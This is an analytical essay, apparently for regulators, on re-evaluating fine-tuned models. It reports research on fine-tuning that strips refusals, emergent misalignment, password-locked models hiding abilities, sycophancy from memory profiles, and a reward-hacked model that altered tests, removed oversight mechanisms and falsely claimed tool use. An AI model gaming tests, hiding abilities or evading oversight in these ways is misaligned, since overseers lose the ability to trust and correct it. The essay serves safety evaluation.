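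As well as harmful requests, the tester needs ordinary requests that the model should answer, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Some ordinary requests should come from the customer's task and some should be unrelated to it. Others should sound dangerous but be safe, like the 250 prompts of this kind in XSTest, a public test set. For the clinic model, such a request could be a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of morphine. The clinic should also add harmful requests from its own field, and MedSafetyBench, a public collection of harmful medical requests, would be a reasonable start.

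Running the same prompts on both models makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the provider of the letters adapter tries 440 harmful requests, and the base model complies with 22 (5%) and the adapted model with 35 (8%). If each model had been given a separate, unrelated set of prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. With the same prompts, the tester can look at those on which the models differ. Suppose the adapted model newly complies with 20 and newly refuses 7. If the adapter had no effect, each of these 27 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The 20 new answers are also worth reading because they may have something in common.

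Each prompt should be run several times. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama model that scolded a user for requesting abuse of Asian students, then wrote the abuse on another attempt. Detecting rare behaviour takes many attempts. The protocol in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) generates 1,000 responses to each of 56 open-ended questions and uses GPT-4o to grade them. If none of 1,000 responses to a question shows the behaviour, its true rate on that question is probably below 0.3%. With ten responses, the equivalent limit is about 26%.

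A provider should test the adapted model with and without its filters. The filtered results are closer to what users will encounter. The unfiltered results show how much now depends on the filters, which matters if they are weaker in some languages or a fault disables them.

### Why a single score misleads

Repeating the same training recipe can produce models with noticeably different scores. Fraser and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They tested the results with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Both figures were far above the base model's, so either run would have revealed the damage. But a nine-point gap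 is large enough to make a countermeasure look effective when it isn't, or to hide the effect of one that works.

How this affects the exemption depends on what the regulator is approving. If one clinic wants to use one model, it can test that model directly, and the other seeds don't matter. A provider that wants approval for a procedure that will produce a million adapters trained on people's letters would have to train and test many of them, with different people's letters and different seeds, and report the worst results along with the average.

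The choice of prompts and grader can change whether a model appears to have become safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters for four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from several public sets. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set. During Llama-3.2-1B's training on Alpaca, one grader measured an increase in compliance while another measured a decrease in harmful content. Both results can be correct, because a model may comply with a harmful request by writing something harmless.

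Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions, whose correct answers were single letters, learned the format so thoroughly that they answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the model that graded the answers, marked many of these letters as unsafe. The most accurate adapted version of Qwen-3-8B appeared to rise from 6.8% harmful answers to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the grader was misclassifying a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

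The clinic model could have a milder version of this problem. Patient notes are terse and full of abbreviations, and a model trained on 100 million tokens of them might answer everything in that style. An automatic grader designed for chat might then give almost meaningless scores. A clinician reading 50 answers would notice the problem within minutes.

An average can also hide a serious change in one area. Qi and colleagues found that malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories after harmless fine-tuning. A regulator that cares mostly about cyber-attacks should look at the malware results separately.

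### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, and did not find it in a model trained on secure code.

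How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. A regulator should therefore fix the questions before anyone sees the results.

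Researchers at OpenAI followed up this work with more kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. One version, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers had no such effect, which suggests that neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning in general caused the misalignment.

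The researchers looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found one, which they named the "toxic persona", that responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

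Later work supports much of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They strengthened individual features in models that had behaved normally and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken during the harmful training, and restoring some of them can bring the model back to normal.

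It is less clear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each model and secure code as the control. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more became misaligned with one seed, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size as the base of the letters adapter and the clinic model. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

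But insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them scored worse on the alignment test. This is partly unsurprising, because the test covers harm and safety, and the models were trained to be careless about both. Only seven of the 12 scored worse on a second test, which measured truthfulness. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, even when their original training data had been chosen to encourage good behaviour. So a provider cannot assume that a well-behaved base model will stay that way after fine-tuning.

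The result most relevant to the letters adapter is in an appendix to the OpenAI study. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of text written by people, some good and some full of mistakes. The models quickly became slightly incoherent, and a few of their garbled answers looked malicious. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the toxic persona feature was only weakly active. The datasets covered mathematics, code and general questions rather than letters, and the researchers don't rule out a real effect from nastier material. A user whose correspondence consists of threats would deserve a closer look. For most people's letters, weakened refusals and occasional nonsense seem more likely than misalignment.

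The laboratory model raises a different concern, because it learns from a grader. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and again found broad misalignment. In a more realistic experiment, they trained a model on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model had altered the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more likely to remove oversight mechanisms and to claim to have an answer that required a tool it didn't have. If the biology company's grader has a loophole, a standard test of the finished model could easily miss the resulting misbehaviour, so someone should check the grader as well.

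### Medical fine-tuning and the clinic model

A clinic's notes mostly record competent care, so the experiments with bad medical advice are less worrying for a clinic than they sound. In the OpenAI study, correct health answers did no detectable harm. When the researchers mixed correct answers with subtly wrong ones, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the data was wrong. An error rate that high in a clinic's notes would be a more urgent problem than its effect on the model. However, a quarter is not a safe limit, because the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

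A more realistic danger is that fine-tuning simply makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts and finds no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards the model for answering, which may make it less likely to refuse. This would only partly apply to training on notes, since notes don't answer questions. The paper recommends making safety evaluation mandatory in developing medical models, and such an evaluation could be a condition of the clinic's exemption.

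There is less evidence on fine-tuning with legal data. The OpenAI study shows that training a model on wrong legal advice can cause broad misalignment, while training on correct advice doesn't. But its data was synthetic, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a law firm trains a model on its own files.

The choice of models also limits what a regulator can conclude from these experiments. Even the 2026 papers mostly use GPT-4o or open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. These are close enough to the clinic model's base, an open-weight model of moderate size, for the results to apply. The laboratory model has a frontier base, so the provider would have to run its own tests.

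### What countermeasures restore and what they cost

Mixing safety examples into the customer's data is the simplest remedy. Qi and colleagues added pairs of harmful requests and refusals to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of worst-grade answers was 31.8% without these pairs, 19.7% with 500 of them and 22.1% with 1,000. It was 5.5% before fine-tuning, so the best mixture reversed slightly less than half of the increase. The researchers didn't measure whether adding the pairs made the model less useful.

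The SafeLoRA method works on the finished adapter and needs no extra data. Many developers release both an early version of a model, which only predicts text, and a version with safety training. Subtracting the early version's weights from the safety-trained version's roughly shows the changes that made the model safe. SafeLoRA compares each part of the adapter with these changes. Where the two differ by more than a chosen amount, it replaces that part with its projection, the portion that agrees with the safety training.

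Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary adapters at several settings. The table shows four of their 16 combinations of model and task, giving the percentage of task questions answered correctly, then the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary adapter | SafeLoRA, safest version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
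| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 46.3 / 6.0 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

In the first row, the safest version kept only about a sixth of the improvement in mathematics, while the most accurate version kept nearly all of it and was still safer than the ordinary adapter. In the last row, SafeLoRA made the model worse at its task and less safe. A rule requiring modifiers to use SafeLoRA would therefore sometimes reduce safety. Requiring a test result and letting modifiers choose the method seems better.

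Stopping training early may be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few steps and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure-code control. On average these copies had learned 93% of the task, though one had learned only 75%. Customers of a service such as OpenAI's cannot usually choose from so many saved copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers reduced the size of each training step instead. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that learned it equally well and behaved better in general. Stopping early also failed with the reckless medical advice, where misalignment always appeared before the model had learned 90% of the task.

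A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data probably hid part of the problem.

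Hidden misbehaviour is a general problem for before-and-after tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three countermeasures used in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, and some of the prompts that triggered it were entirely harmless. A tester who uses only a standard list of questions might wrongly conclude that such a model had been fixed. Adding prompts that resemble the training data and repeating the same questions under different standing instructions would help, though nobody can test every context.

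There are fewer ways to make the letters adapter safer than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found that having GPT-4o lightly rewrite human text before training reduced both incoherence and apparent misalignment. Rewriting the letters this way would make the adapter safer but remove some of the style the user wanted. The provider would probably do better to mix in safety examples, stop training early and rely on its filters. The clinic can use all of these methods, and also SafeLoRA if the developer has published both versions of the base model, but it would need someone who knows how to apply them.

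### Memory and user profiles

A model can also change its behaviour towards a user without any training. The best-studied effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recruited 38 US college students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the student's context, and had another model judge whether each reply said that the user had done something wrong.

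The researchers tested the models with the full conversation history and with a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those that commercial chatbots save. The profile raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile but a 25% increase with the full history. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either.

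As a control, the researchers also gave the models invented conversations that contained nothing about the user. These alone raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect therefore comes from having any long conversation in the input, and a provider that tested memory against an empty input would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the profile.

The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. When a model had correctly inferred a student's views, its explanations matched those views more closely, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some users would call this good personalisation. A test cannot show whether it is excessive, because that depends on what one thinks a political explanation is for.

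The sample is small and includes only students, and the result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But examples placed in a model's input can produce emergent misalignment even without training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which bad medical or security advice in the input led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time.

An approval rule could still sensibly ignore memory, because a saved profile changes every day and the user or provider can delete it. The provider can test the feature once for all users by running the same advice questions with an empty memory, with irrelevant conversations and with a range of invented user profiles. If the provider also offers an adapter, the same test should include it, because a user with a letters adapter will probably also have memory switched on, and no published experiment has measured the two together.

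## Estimating how much capability a modification adds

A fine-tuned model can score higher than its base model on a test of dangerous knowledge because training taught it something new, drew out an ability it already had but rarely showed, or removed refusals that kept it from answering. The score alone doesn't distinguish these effects, but a regulator who reviewed only the base model should respond to each differently.

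### Teaching, drawing out and removing refusals

Suppose the biology company's base model scored 10% on such a test and the fine-tuned version scores 60%. If fine-tuning added a capability the base model lacked, the review of the base model was accurate but is a poor guide to the modified one. Other customers would need similar data to get the same result, so the regulator can concentrate on this model.

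If training drew out an existing ability, the review underestimated the base model. Other customers could probably draw it out with very little data too, so restricting this company would achieve little, and the regulator should retest the base model. If training removed a refusal, the base model already had the ability, and the risk depends on whether the provider's filters still block the dangerous answers.

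Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why ordinary tests fail to distinguish teaching a model a new ability from drawing out one it already has. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it and a model that lacks it can start with identical scores, and both can improve with training. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much information the model absorbs during training. An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 25% counts as two bits, and an answer to which it assigned 100% counts as zero.

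excess description length = total cost of the training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it − number of training examples × average cost of a new answer after training

For example, suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at two bits per answer, and both end up at 0.2 bits per answer. If the first reaches that level after five examples, its excess is about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, and it almost certainly had the ability already. If the second improves steadily over 2,000 examples, its excess averages 0.9 bits per example and totals 1,800 bits.

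*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to science questions. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. A provider could calculate the figure from its training logs if the model had been trained on examples with set answers, as the formula assumes. The laboratory model learns from grades on its own attempts, so its provider would need a separate training run on worked answers.

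### How little it takes to recover a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with hidden abilities. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

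On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries less information than a full answer. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Training on a customer's harmless-looking problems could therefore bring out abilities in related subjects that the data doesn't cover.

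Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many the researchers used. With grades instead of demonstrations, reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability, but it sometimes failed when the locked model was too weak to produce any good attempts. These hidden abilities were artificial, and may have been easier to recover than natural ones because the researchers had first trained the models to perform the tasks well. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later compared several recovery methods on similar models. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well.

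Training very few weights can also have a large effect. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of it. Even the smaller of the two adapters described earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model has 33 million weights, hundreds of times as many.

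Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turn this into a possible test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. An auditor trains only a fraction of an adapter's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it with fewer weights or less training than other models need. With 5% of the weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64% of its full-training score for falsely claiming to have run code, a behaviour earlier researchers had observed in it. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The method tests for behaviours, not abilities, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it yet.

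### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores are hard to compare, because a ten-point rise may be trivial on one test and remarkable on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert improvements into a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

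1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and then modified.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would produce the score p* without the modification.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the base model took 1.5 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 262 million tokens in total. The usual rule of thumb is 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 6 billion × 262 million ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 0.06% of the original training.

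Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Dividing that figure by 1.5 × 10²² gives a gain of more than 20. On translation Toolformer didn't improve significantly, so its gain there was about 1. The estimated gain can therefore be very large or negligible depending on the test. The comparison with GPT-3 also somewhat overstates the gain from fine-tuning, because Toolformer could look things up and GPT-3 couldn't.

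Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from training models, partly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. On a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the training compute, although the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times the training compute. About 10% of the benchmarks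 showed essentially no improvement.

Epoch AI had to guess which base each reasoning model came from, and calls its estimates highly uncertain. It estimates that training and longer reasoning at the time of use contributed about equally to the Claude models' gain over their bases. A reviewer comparing the laboratory model with its base should therefore allow both the same amount of reasoning. Otherwise, the reviewer will attribute to the company's training a gain that any user could get from the base.

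The provider also shouldn't assume that a gain measured on a small model holds for a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on replacing an older network design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gain was about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 at 10¹⁷. Fine-tuning may behave differently from changes in network design, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that some improvements do work consistently across sizes.

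The estimate is least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a reviewer cares about most, because the provider has no larger models to compare them with. Suppose a provider's models score 42% when trained with 10²⁵ operations and 58% with 10²⁶, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points. Fine-tuning the larger model raises its score to 66%. If the trend continued in a straight line, those 8 points would be equivalent to training with √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much compute. But the provider has never trained a model with 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it can't check whether the trend continues.

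### Whether an adapter adds less than full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in 2025, suggests that small adapters often match full fine-tuning, so a drafter cannot rely on an adapter's small size to limit the capability it adds. The company trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each setting. On small and medium datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. They fell behind when the dataset was too large for them, or when they covered only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another.

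In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' explanation is that grades contain little information. If each attempt yields about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights. By the same estimate, the biology company's 5,000 problems with 16 attempts each yield 80,000 bits in one pass, so a limit on adapter size would hardly restrict what its model could learn.

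Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so independent tests are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the work on Qwen3-4B and also found that adapters could match full fine-tuning when data was limited. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, adapters need only about 67% of the compute. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that adapters introduce new directions into the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and cause the model to forget less of what it knew before. Two versions with equal scores on the customer's task may therefore behave differently on other tasks.

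An exemption for adapters alone would be easy to exploit. The clinic could train an adapter on its notes instead of changing all the weights, and might well end up with a model just as good at its work.

### What reinforcement fine-tuning adds on specialist tasks

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) shows how much specialist training can improve a model at chess. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on chess data and then trained with reinforcement learning surpassed leading open-source reasoning models at the game. Training the model first to predict the best move gave the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of moves gave comparable play and more faithful reasoning. A reviewer who relied on the laboratory model's written reasoning to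 judge its capabilities might be similarly misled.

The biology company should probably expect a smaller gain, because many biological answers need an experiment or an expert to check them, while a chess program can grade any move almost instantly.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites theoretical work arguing that later training can succeed only if the original model already gives good answers enough probability. In reinforcement learning, for example, if all 16 attempts at a problem score 0, none of them beats the batch average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.9¹⁶). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%.

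The provider can therefore roughly estimate how much training will add before it starts, by counting how many of the 5,000 problems the base model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Training will probably add little if the model solves almost none of them, but if it solves most of them occasionally, training could make it reliable, which may matter a great deal in a laboratory. The estimate is imprecise because practice on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones.

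### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to make one version that almost never refused requests, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

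OpenAI compared the modified versions with the original, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and with o3, its own closed model. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals so that safeguards would not hide the model's ability.

Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had targeted this skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. On tests run with SecureBio,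 a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Cybersecurity training added very little capability. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model must chain several steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon. The model already had extensive general training in these skills, and narrow training in hacking didn't improve them much.

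OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The study could have underestimated what an attacker might achieve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. On the other hand, the researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same worst-case training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model. Still, the design is much more informative than a test of the released model,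 which would have recorded 0% for an ability the model already had.

The numbers apply to models from 2025. A regulator reviewing a newer base model should ask its developer for an equivalent study of that model.

### When fine-tuning seems to add little

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning often adds little to what a model can do. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that fine-tuned models scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than their base models when tested directly. Most of that lead disappeared once the base models had also had a chance to become familiar with the tasks, and several fine-tuned versions then scored below their base. The exceptions included models trained on a stronger model's answers, which kept a consistent advantage. If the biology company used a more capable model to write worked solutions, a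 reviewer should expect a more lasting gain.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compares what models answer with what a simple classifier, called a probe, can read from their internal activity. For Llama 3.1-8B, later training raised answer accuracy by up to 14 to 57 percentage points, depending on the task, but raised probe accuracy by about 5 points at most. The information was apparently in the model already, and training mostly helped the model use it.

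*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same view, a proof that a base model with the fine-tuning data in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model. The main result assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not show what a customer could do with a real model.

Individual fine-tuning could still be harmful despite these findings, because an attacker, like any other user, benefits from an ability only when the model reliably uses it. If fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, the review of the base model has to include a serious attempt to draw them out too. A small further gain from fine-tuning after such a review would be good evidence for an exemption, but without that review, the regulator will have underestimated every model built on that base.

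### What to measure for the laboratory model

The adapter trained on letters needs little of this work because private correspondence is unlikely to teach a model anything dangerous, so the provider can concentrate on testing refusals. Training on the clinic's notes is meant to improve the model's medical skill, so a short test of hazardous biology before and after training would be a sensible precaution.

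For the laboratory model, the provider should test several versions on the same unseen problems, with the same tools and thinking time. These scores are invented:

| Version | Score | What the rise from the previous row mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as released | 12% | |
| Base model without refusals | 41% | Ability hidden by refusals |
| The same version after brief practice on similar problems | 52% | Ability drawn out by practice |
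| The company's version without refusals | 60% | Further effect of the company's training |

The division is approximate because brief practice may teach the model a little, and longer practice might draw out more of the ability it already had. The last difference, 8 points, could also be partly chance. With 200 problems, its standard error is about 5 points, or somewhat less because both versions answer the same questions, so the provider would need several times as many problems to be confident in the gain.

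If the original reviewers saw only the 12% result, nobody can reasonably call the company's version a minor change, even though the company's own training added just 8 points. If they had already measured the base model at 52%, the change might be minor, depending on which problems the model had newly learned to solve. An eight-point gain on naming molecules would worry a reviewer much less than the same gain on working out why a virus culture had failed.

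The problems should include hazardous tasks outside the company's own field, since training in one area can draw out ability in another. Human experts' scores on the same problems would help a reviewer judge whether the model had gone from giving unreliable help to giving expert advice. The reviewer should also find out whether the company's data contains unpublished results or laboratory know-how. OpenAI's researchers had no such material from this company, so their modest results are only weak evidence that the material would add little.

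Only the provider can do most of this, because the company doesn't hold the weights and can't make a version without refusals. The provider would have to keep that version private and delete it afterwards.

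## Setting the limit by training compute

Training compute is the obvious basis for a limit because a modifier can calculate it before training begins, which makes the limit the easiest to administer. The European Union already uses it to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that used it similarly.

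### The one-third threshold in the EU

Under the AI Act, a company can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. A downstream modifier who uses more than that presumptively becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission settled on this threshold in July 2025, after a public consultation in April and May.

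Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of such a change. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission intends to assess each case individually, so a modification that uses little compute but drastically changes the model could still qualify. The Commission's *General FAQ* says more simply that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. A clinic that read only the FAQ would conclude that compute alone determines whether it becomes a provider.

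Many modifiers don't know how much compute went into training the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations and that a language model is general-purpose at 10²³.

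The European Commission gives several reasons for the one-third threshold. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that authorities and companies building on the model would want new documentation. Such a modification would also use a great deal of data, which is relevant to the Act's rules on copyright and summaries of training data. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk.

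These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they don't explain why it should be one third and not a tenth or a half. The guidelines contain no experiment or calculation that leads to this figure. The argument about foresight also suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of any modification that uses less than a third of the original compute. The experiments on refusals described earlier make that hard to believe.

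The reason for using a share of the original compute is more convincing. If a modifier trains all of a model's P weights on d tokens, and the original training used D tokens, the threshold is

6 × P × d > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, which simplifies to d > D ÷ 3

The number of weights cancels out, so whether a model is large or small, the modifier reaches the limit by using a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

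The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold, which it chose mainly with larger modifications in mind. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as the technology and market change, so the one-third figure may no longer be current.

### When the original provider does the training

The one-third test applies only to downstream modifiers. Once the main training run starts, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore use more compute on later training than on the original run without creating a new model.

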